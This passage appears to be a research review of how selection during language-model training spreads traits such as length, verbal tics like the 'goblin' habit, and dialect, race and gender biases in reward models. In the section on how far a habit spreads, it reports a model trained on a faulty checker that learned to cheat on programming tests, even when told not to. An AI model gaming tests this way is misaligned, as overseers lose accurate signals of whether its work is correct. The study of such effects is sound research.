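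For the second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Each condition had three runs, each with 1,600 questions and eight responses per question.

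They then tested the models on 512 questions, trying two different wrong hints on each question. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named that option than when it named the other. This measure is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the measure was near zero. The covariance estimates were within 0.033 of the measured changes.

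The threshold makes sense with four answer options. A random hint is right 25% of the time, so hints in the 25% condition carried no information, and copying them would earn no more than guessing. Copying hints that are right 50% of the time earns twice as much as guessing. The 10% hints did carry information, because the option they named was probably wrong. But avoiding that option would only raise a guesser's accuracy from 25% to 30%, which may be too small a gain for the model to have learned to do so in 100 updates.

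This is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the simulation, because copying hints causes some of the correct answers rather than merely accompanying them. The reward doesn't depend on the hint, but when hints are usually right, copying them often produces the right answer. Copying becomes a fault when a hint is wrong.

The third experiment tracked traits inside the network. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers applied one with 32,768 features to a middle layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and had the model answer grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They chose the five features that correlated most positively with correct answers (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five that correlated most negatively (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls with correlations near zero. They then trained the model for 20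 updates, rewarding correct answers and changing only the later layers so that a given text always had the same feature values.

Features generally became more active if they had accompanied correct answers and less active if they had accompanied wrong ones. For these ten features, the changes estimated from the covariance closely matched those measured on fresh samples, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. When the researchers trained all the layers instead, selection and changes in representation sometimes had opposite effects on a feature's activity. Over the first three updates, selection alone would have raised one feature's activity by 0.10, but it fell by about 0.05 because the network came to represent the same text with about 0.15 less of the feature.

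Learned reward models can also produce hitchhiking. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that best-of-n selection using reward models with no preference for a trait still made the trait more common when it tended to appear in higher-quality responses.

The weight in the covariance is an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before, so the researchers had to train the new policy before they could calculate it. The close numerical agreement therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted these changes. Because the equation is an identity, the slope of 1.02 mainly confirms that 512 sampled outputs were enough to estimate both sides.

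A forecast would require rules for how rewards change the probabilities and how the covariance changes as the policy changes. The initial correlations predicted which way the features would move, but not how far. The features levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers during training kept rising. The earlier calculations for repeated rounds are forecasts only because they assume perfect imitation and fixed acceptance probabilities.

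### Noise and the winner's curse

Suppose that the reward is gold quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among outputs with reward R, average quality is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid R]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(R-\mu)$$

where μ is the mean of both quality and reward, and the two variances are those of quality and noise. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of the apparent gain among selected outputs is noise. For example, the top 10% of outputs by reward score 2.48 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but their true quality is only 1.24 above it. If the trainer scored them again with fresh noise, their average reward would fall to about 1.24.

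Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Another name is regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it. Animal breeders use the same fraction to predict how much of a selected advantage will appear in the offspring.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the one that scored highest on a small test set became the candidate to keep. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Noise can also make harmful changes look like improvements. A change that truly lowers the score by one standard deviation of the noise still appears to raise it 16% of the time,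 and in those cases the apparent improvement averages about half a standard deviation.

The winner's curse inflates the reward, but it favours a trait only if the noise is larger for outputs with that trait. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case for hiring and admissions. It assumes two groups of candidates with the same distribution of quality and scores that are right on average, but noisier for one group. The group with noisier scores is over-represented when the employer selects fewer than half of the candidates and under-represented when the employer selects more than half.

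The same calculation applies to model outputs. Suppose half of them have some trait, perhaps a format the judge rarely sees. The judge scores ordinary outputs exactly, but its scores for outputs with the trait include noise with the same variance as quality. A filter that keeps the top 10% overall accepts 6.2% of the ordinary outputs and 13.8% of those with the trait, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 69%. The kept outputs with the trait are worse on average, with quality 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.97 for the kept ordinary outputs. Keeping the top 10% of each group instead would raise the average quality of all kept outputs from 1.39 to 1.50. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always improve quality under their assumptions.

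Some evidence suggests that rewards for language models are least accurate on unusual outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a learned reward model for best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as n increased, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Normally distributed noise of constant size would not cause this fall, because quality would keep rising with n, though more slowly than the reward. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger samples containing more answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

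To test a remedy, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error on a new answer measured how unusual the answer was, and they subtracted it from the reward. With this correction, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%, compared with 80.3% when they ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer. These results fit the noise route, with unusualness as the trait, but they don't rule out direct reward. If a reward model overrates the same kind of odd answer every time, its error is effectively a bias rather than noise, and editing an answer to be odd in that way would raise its average reward.

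### Correlations among accepted outputs

Filtering can also create a correlation between two previously unrelated properties. In the original 1,000-answer example, 40% of long answers and 40% of short answers were good. Of the 250 long answers that passed, 160 were good (64%). Of the 150 short ones that passed, 120 were good (80%). A short answer usually had to be good to pass, while a long one could sometimes pass because of its length.

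Acceptance is a *collider* here, a variable with two or more causes:

$$\text{length}\;\rightarrow\;\text{acceptance}\;\leftarrow\;\text{quality}$$

Independent causes of a collider can become correlated among cases where the collider has the same value. Long answers were less often good than short ones among the accepted answers, and also among the rejected ones, where 16% of long answers and 23% of short answers were good. Length and quality were unrelated only across all the answers together. But this pattern depends on how the causes combine. If length had multiplied every answer's acceptance probability by the same factor, instead of adding 0.2, length and quality would have remained independent among the accepted answers.

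The filter was lenient with long answers, but someone who examined only the accepted answers could wrongly conclude that it must have been strict with them, since so many of the long answers it kept are bad. They could also wrongly conclude that the policy's answers get worse as they get longer.

Confounding occurs when two variables have a common cause. Comparing cases with the same value of that cause removes the false correlation, whereas comparing cases with the same value of a common effect creates one. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) makes this distinction for training data, and notes that a model trained on a selected dataset learns relationships that hold within the dataset but may not hold outside it. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) similarly argues that selection can lead a model to associate things that are independent in the world.

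A policy that imitated the accepted answers perfectly would reproduce the new correlation, which would distort measurements in the next round. Now 64% of the policy's long answers and 80% of its short ones would be good. The same filter would accept 62% of the long answers and 50% of the short ones, a gap of 12 percentage points, down from 20 in the first round. Lengthening any answer without changing its quality would still raise its acceptance probability by 0.2, but a trainer who saw the smaller gap might conclude that the filter's preference for length had weakened. Direct reward and hitchhiking now work in opposite directions, and comparing acceptance rates shows only their sum.

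### When is a trait spurious?

Researchers often call a trait such as length *spurious*. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) defines spurious factors as those that do not causally influence the true reward, and gives response length as an example. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides attributes into causal and spurious, and assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal ones.

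These definitions concern gold quality, while the three routes concern acceptance. A reward can depend directly on a trait that is not spurious, such as a correct final answer, and a spurious trait can be selected through any of the routes.

Length is a hard case because a longer answer sometimes contains information the reader needs. Adding a missing oven temperature to a recipe makes it five words longer and much better, while pasting in the whole recipe twice adds far more words without improving it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of lengthening with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers won more often when the researchers asked for more detail and less often when they asked for brevity. They conclude that length affects the judge's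 choice mainly through the amount of information in the answer.

Even if only the information in an answer matters, adding information takes words, so a filter that removes the advantage of long answers also removes some of the advantage of complete ones. Whether length is spurious also depends on the prompt. If a user asks for at most 50 words, length is part of what makes an answer good.

The term "spurious" is therefore clear only once we specify the prompts, the standard of quality and the edit. For a given set of prompts, a trait is spurious if it correlates with acceptance but changing it, with the rest of the output fixed, would not change gold quality. By this definition, repetition and padding are spurious in most settings. Answer length, as it varies in a policy's ordinary output, is partly spurious and partly a sign of needed content.

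Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They require only that length not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. School mathematics suits this test because a correct solution can be short or long. They compared correct solutions averaging 171 words with wordier versions averaging 477, and checked how often a reward model ranked each above a wrong answer. Some newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, showed the opposite bias and ranked concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones.

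## Length, formatting and verbal habits

A policy picks up a surface trait, such as length or the overuse of a word, in three steps. The reward must correlate with the trait, the selected sample must contain more of it than the policy's ordinary output, and the trained policy must show more of it on new prompts. *Absorption* is the change in how often the policy shows the trait after training. It can be smaller than the change in the sample, and it can extend to prompts where nobody rewarded the trait. Researchers rarely measure all three steps for the same trait, so the evidence for each step comes mostly from different models.

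### What reward models favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content by comparing pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each trait, they took 100 questions and used RATE's two rewrites to make pairs in which one answer had more of the trait. Four reward models and three language-model judges chose between the answers, and the researchers compared these choices with the majority choice of three human raters.

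The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Human raters mostly shared the preference for structure, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement rate across all five traits was 39.4%.

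Some of these preferences probably began in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from that data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had structure, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the edited pairs, the amount of a trait had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. In ordinary comparisons, jargon may accompany expertise, so annotators can prefer answers with jargon without liking the jargon itself. A reward model trained on their choices may then reward the jargon itself.

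Newer reward models still have biases, but different ones. As the previous section described, some now rank concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones. Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A filter built on such a model would discard many correct but tentative answers, and could teach a policy to state its guesses as facts.

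They found a subtler bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. For each text, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others. The average absolute correlation between this measure and the rewards was weak, at around 0.1, but some pairings of reward model and language model reached 0.2 to 0.4.

How much selection changes length, formatting or verbal habits depends on their correlation with reward among answers to the same prompt, which can be much weaker than the correlation across all texts. On RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, length had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the rewards from an older model and 0.27 with those from a leading newer one. But among 64 answers to the same everyday prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models. By the formula for graded rewards,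 keeping the best of 64 would shift the average length by about 0.23 standard deviations, or 23 words if the standard deviation is 100 words. A trainer could easily overlook that shift in one round, though it may add up over several.

### Training on answers chosen for a trait

How a trait passes from training samples to the model is easiest to study when researchers select for that trait on purpose. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) called this *active inheritance*. In the version closest to ordinary rejection sampling, Llama-2-7B generated ten answers to each prompt. The researchers kept either the longest answer or the one with the most varied vocabulary, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. In a third test, they used prompts that tend to draw out offensive text and kept the least toxic continuation. For comparison, they also trained models on answers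 picked at random.

| Trait | Before training | After random selection | After selection for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD score) | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |

All three traits moved in the intended direction, but the random column shows that fine-tuning a model on its own unselected answers also changes it. Variety of vocabulary rose by 16.5 points, 6.7 of which came without any selection for it. Selection changed length by 27 tokens, but a before-and-after comparison shows a change of only 15.

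The comparison with random answers matters even more when another model writes the training answers. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model than Llama, wrote 148 tokens on average before training and 313 after training on Llama's longest answers. Training on random Llama answers raised the average to 290, so selecting the longest ones added only 23 tokens.

Selection for length failed in one setting, where the pool contained answers from five different models. Llama-2-7B wrote 326 tokens after training on the longest answers and 344 after training on random ones. Enlarging the pool from 5 answers per prompt to 25 did not help with length, although it did increase the gain in vocabulary variety. A trainer therefore can't assume that a trait will increase as much in the policy as it does in the selected sample.

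Current models also change in ways unrelated to the selected trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models towards 24 behavioural traits, one at a time, by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The models changed in some characteristic ways whichever trait was the target, which the researchers call *drift*. Drift moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base version, the model before post-training. Without a control run, a before-and-after measurement of a single trait mixes the effects of drift and selection.

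### Length growth and how to reverse it

Longer answers were an early known side effect of training on human preferences. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which models learned little except to write longer answers. Reward models commonly favoured long answers at that time. Some now favour short ones, so the same kind of training could make answers either longer or shorter.

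The problem recurs in reasoning models, whose written reasoning often grows longer during reinforcement learning even when the reward only checks the final answer. One remedy, Group Filtered Policy Optimization, from *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), samples a larger group of responses than usual and keeps only the shortest, or those with the most reward per token. The second criterion can still keep a long response if its reward is high enough. The method gives the discarded responses zero weight and compares the rewards of the kept responses only with one another, as GRPO would if they were the whole group. The resulting policy writes shorter responses than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

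A newer method changes response length without changing the reward. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates extra responses and selects the training group from them, favouring short correct responses and long incorrect ones while keeping the original ratio of correct to incorrect. Suppose a policy writes eight correct responses and eight incorrect ones, and half of each are long. GRPO gives each correct response a weight of +1 and each incorrect one −1, so weight and length are uncorrelated. If the trainer keeps only the four short correct responses and the four long incorrect ones, the weights stay the same, but now every short response has a positive weight and every long one has a negative weight. Training therefore makes the short responses more probable and the long ones less probable.

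In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this procedure cut response length by 30% to 70% and preserved reasoning performance. Because the reward function has no term for length, this is good evidence that selection alone can change a surface trait. It also suggests that much of the length these models had acquired was unnecessary for correct answers.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has absorbed a trait. Shuieh and colleagues planted irrelevant features in training data, such as a date or common word that appeared in the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. The feature appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training pairs. They trained 162 versions of Llama models across three model sizes, three training methods and nine datasets. Planting the feature in more pairs lowered accuracy on some tasks, barely changed it on others, and occasionally raised it. They measured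 only accuracy, so a stable score could mean that the model ignored the feature or that it learned the feature and still answered as accurately.

### The goblins

A harmless verbal habit spread through several generations of ChatGPT's models before anyone found its source. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked it to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that the finding caused little concern.

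The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, created by a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation) that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

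The prompt invited whimsy, which could explain some of this. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

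OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors. The audit shows that answers containing creature words tended to score higher, but not whether the words themselves raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Separating the two effects would require replacing the goblin with a plainer comparison and scoring the answer again. OpenAI reported the share of datasets in which answers with these words had an advantage, but not how large the advantage was.

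The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. A single change to the model could produce both this rise and the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. If training raises a word's log-odds by 0.7 on every prompt, its frequency roughly doubles wherever it is rare. It might go from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt, and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. Most mentions would still come from the small group of users whose answers are generated with the prompt.

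OpenAI then proposed a feedback loop in which the model's own outputs carried the habit into later training. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Proposed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
| Some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words | The reward favoured them in 76.2% of audited datasets |
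| The model writes the words more often | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| The model's outputs go into supervised fine-tuning data | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data had many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| Fine-tuning strengthens the habit | Inferred |

GPT-5.5 used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. This increase would be expected from the loop. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so its training may have included the faulty reward as well as the contaminated data. OpenAI did not describe a training run that kept the reward but removed the creature words from the fine-tuning data, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

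OpenAI changed both its prompts and its training to address the problem. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the prompt that led to most of the mentions but did not change the model. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out data with creature words. A search had found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. For GPT-5.5, which was already trained, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt used in Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

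### A phrase tied to one kind of prompt

The Allen Institute for AI released the full post-training data for Tülu 3, so outsiders can rerun the training with different data, which they can't do with a commercial model. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched this data for the origins of odd behaviour. Most of their evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of datasets rather than on reward-selected outputs, so it tests the imitation step by itself.

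Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct." Its training data contained more than 100,000 examples of this, and 93% of the prompts with parts labelled "1." and "2." had an answer with the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained new models on mixtures of these examples and similar ones from which they had deleted the phrase, varying the number of each. When none of the training examples had the phrase, the model never wrote it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. In the mixtures, the models wrote the phrase more often when a larger share of the examples contained it. They conclude that the model learns a probability of using the phrase on this kind of prompt.

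This is close to the perfect imitation assumed in the earlier calculations. It also means a trainer can weaken a habit without finding every instance of it. Deleting the phrase from some of the examples makes the model use it less often, and the model stops using it if the phrase is deleted from all of them.

The phrase is an easy case because the prompts that trigger it are similar in training and in use. In other cases, the model tied a behaviour to a feature of the prompt that the developers hadn't meant to matter. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those appearances were in a single coding dataset.

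Formatting can affect length in the same way. Tülu 3's training data included information-extraction exercises with headings such as "Context:" and a request for a one-word reply. The researchers formatted 1,500 logic questions like these exercises, but without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often skipping its working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, changed little on the same questions, which suggests that the cause was Tülu 3's training data rather than the questions being harder to read.

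Murray and colleagues also tried to correct a model's habit of contradicting true premises. About 250 of its training examples corrected false premises in questions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to deny true premises in questions of the same form, and told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The researchers reduced the error either by removing some of the corrections or by adding questions of the same form with true premises, which the original data had lacked. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

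Later training didn't reliably remove such habits. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from before and after two further training stages, one using preference comparisons and the other reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Across these versions, the habits that the researchers measured generally survived, but they sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which.

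### How far a habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small models on varied requests whose answers all contained the word "goblin", with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." before every request. Then they counted how often the models used the word with that prompt and with other system prompts. In some runs, they added a penalty for changing the model's original behaviour when it had no system prompt.

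| Model and training | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

Every training answer had a goblin, but the models mentioned one in only 56% to 60% of their answers with the prompt they had trained with. The habit also spread to other prompts, where the models produced 70% to 84% as many goblins as with the training prompt.

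How far a behaviour spread depended on the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 system prompts and four behaviours, training 120 models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its state without a system prompt. The farther a prompt moved this activity, the more the behaviour stayed with that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. They interpret this to mean that training changes either the model's default character, which influences its behaviour everywhere, or a more local character.

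One of the prompts asked for a playful mentor, much as the Nerdy prompt did. After training with it, the model mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average for the others. This fits the concentration that OpenAI found. It is also consistent with the spread to other prompts, because a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% of answers would barely affect a difference of that size. Such a rise could still be noticeable in ChatGPT because it produces so many answers.

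Distance from the default only partly explains the gaps. When the researchers first trained the model to respond to the playful prompt as it would with no prompt, the distance almost vanished. The gap for cheating on programming tests then fell from 18.5 points to zero, as their theory predicts, but the gap for goblins fell only to 51.3 points.

The penalty worked because it specified how the model should behave on prompts outside the training set. Mixing in the original model's own answers to requests without a system prompt worked about as well, and the goblin rate on other prompts fell to 4.0% in Qwen and 5.4% in Llama. Neither method needed examples from the prompts to which the habit had been spreading.

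Behaviour learned from rewards also spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty checker that programs could exploit to pass. The model cheated in 49.8% of its responses with the training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. Adding the penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less on all four prompts they tested, including the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The goblins had persisted on their training prompt, perhaps because every fine-tuning example contained the word. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces, so the penalty may have stopped the cheating before it became common enough to earn rewards.

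Training a model towards one habit can also change its other traits. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, the average change in untargeted traits was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted one (a median ratio of 0.27). For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it comply more often with harmful requests. The side effects of fine-tuning one model predicted those of fine-tuning another fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but they were less predictive of the side effects of reinforcement learning towards the same trait (0.42). These experiments studied broad dispositions rather than verbal habits, but the difference is a reason for caution about using fine-tuning experiments to forecast the effects of a reward.

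A model's use of a trait matches the sample most closely when the training data show both where the trait belongs and where it doesn't, as in the mixtures with and without "I hope it is correct." When the data don't show this, the trait spreads to other contexts. For example, fifteen thousand mentions of goblins under one system prompt contain no information about how to answer under another, so the answers there depend on the parameters the model uses for both. The Price equation likewise gives a trait's frequency in the selected sample only for the prompts the trainer used, so a trainer who wants to know about other prompts has to measure the trait on them.

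## Dialect, race and gender cues

A reward model can pick up a cue to someone's race or gender from the output, as when a reply is written in a particular dialect, or from the prompt, as when the user mentions being a woman. The difference matters because many selection rules compare outputs for the same prompt. Those outputs can differ in dialect, but they all answer the same user.

### Cues in the output

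African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models score text in AAL. They translated 1,843 prompts from the benchmark RewardBench, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into AAL using rules that change grammar and spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

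All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its AAL version, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The preference persisted when the prompt was in AAL, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85. A trainer who used one of these models to select training samples would therefore tend to keep mainstream replies even for users who write in AAL.

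Some of this may be a penalty for awkward text. When AAL speakers rated earlier output from the spelling rules, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also compared reward model scores for 2,365 AAL texts by real speakers, mostly tweets, with scores for mainstream rewrites. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike the text that reward models usually score, so these results don't overturn the first result, but they leave the size of the penalty on natural AAL uncertain.

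*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a more explicit cue, a statement such as "I am a woman." placed in front of an otherwise unchanged response. Each reward model chose between two copies of the same response with different prefixes, so an unbiased model would choose each copy half the time. A Llama 2 model trained on answers from a legal-advice forum chose "I am a woman" over "I am a man" 90% of the time, and over no prefix 99% of the time. When only the worse of two different answers had the woman prefix, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

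The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on forum answers tended to score answers higher with the prefix "I am black" than with "I am white". Those trained on a set of machine-written answers from the AI company Anthropic tended to do the reverse, and usually scored answers highest with no prefix. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but similar ones after training on the same kind of data, which suggests that the preference data supplied most of the bias. Adding training examples with random prefixes greatly reduced the effect on accuracy. Few assistants begin an answer by stating their race, so these results measure how sensitive reward models are to such a cue, not how much selection would change a policy.

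### Cues in the prompt

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured how much the prompt alone changes a reward. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender. In 1,737 of these pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer. For these pairs, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored each response under both versions of the prompt. They kept only responses without racial or gendered words, so the scored text was identical under both.

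| Reward under the white or male prompt minus reward under the Black or female prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The same response scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%.

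The last two rows let us separate two biases, a constant advantage for the white prompt (c) and a bonus that any response gets under the prompt it was written for (t). Since c + t = 0.331 and c − t = 0.153, c is about 0.24 and t about 0.09. For gender, c is about 0.23 and t about 0.15.

The bonus t also describes comparisons within a single prompt. Write r(W, B) for the average reward, under the white prompt, of responses written for the Black prompt, and so on. Rearranging the terms gives

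$$2t=\big[r(W,W)-r(B,W)\big]-\big[r(W,B)-r(B,B)\big]=\big[r(W,W)-r(W,B)\big]+\big[r(B,B)-r(B,W)\big]$$

Each bracket on the right compares two sets of responses under one prompt. On average, responses written for that prompt score t higher than responses written for its counterpart, even though none of them mentions race. The reward model seems to give higher scores to content it associates with the kind of person who appears to be asking.

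### What each selection rule does

| Bias in the reward | Best-of-n or GRPO | One threshold for all prompts | Exact check of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus for a prompt | No effect | Fewer answers to other prompts survive | No effect |
| Penalty for a dialect in the output | The dialect becomes rarer | The dialect becomes rarer, and prompts that elicit it lose answers | No direct effect |
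| Bonus for content tailored to the user | Answers to different groups drift apart | Answers to different groups drift apart | No direct effect |

Adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer wins in best-of-n. In GRPO, the bonus cancels when the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward. Nothing in the usual training of a reward model removes such a constant. Demir and colleagues point out that the model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every reward for that prompt doesn't change these comparisons. Rewards for different prompts therefore have no guaranteed common scale.

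Using one reward threshold for all prompts assumes that rewards are comparable across prompts. Suppose that rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for prompts that mention a Black user and 0.24 for the same prompts with a white user. A trainer who keeps every answer scoring above 1.4 accepts 8.1% of the first group's answers and 12.3% of the second's, so 60% of the answers in the training set are to white users. With 16 answers per prompt, 26% of the Black users' prompts have no accepted answer, compared with 12% of the white users' prompts. Raising the threshold to 2.45 increases the white share to 65%. The effect is smaller if rewards vary more among answers to the same prompt.

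The answers kept for Black users met a higher threshold, averaging 1.85 standard deviations above the mean for their prompts, compared with 1.65 for white users. A policy that imitated these answers perfectly would improve more on the Black users' prompts that remained, so the loss comes from the prompts that were dropped. That loss would matter most where the two groups ask about different things, because whole topics would then be missing from the training data.

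In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps between groups that ask different questions. They gave eight reward models 2,000 expert-written abstracts from each of eight academic fields, each with a prompt asking for an abstract for the paper's title. For every model, average scores differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. If the abstracts are equally good in every field, as the researchers assume, a common threshold would keep more answers for some professions than for others. These groups are occupations, so the result may not carry over to race or gender.

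Best-of-n compares replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel a reward model's penalty on replies in African American Language (AAL). Suppose a policy answers AAL prompts in AAL 10% of the time, and the reward model scores those replies 0.6 standard deviations lower than replies in mainstream English. After one round of best-of-4, every AAL prompt still contributes a reply, but only about 5% of the kept replies are in AAL.

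The bonus for tailored content is harder to notice. Suppose half of a policy's answers are direct and half are reassuring, regardless of who asks. The filter accepts 44% of reassuring answers to women and 40% of direct ones, and the reverse for men. After one round, 52% of the kept answers to women are reassuring, compared with 48% of those to men. These figures reach 72% and 28% after ten rounds if the policy imitates the kept answers perfectly each time. The average across equal numbers of women and men stays at 50% throughout, so a trainer who tracked only that average would miss the shift.

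### From the reward model to the policy

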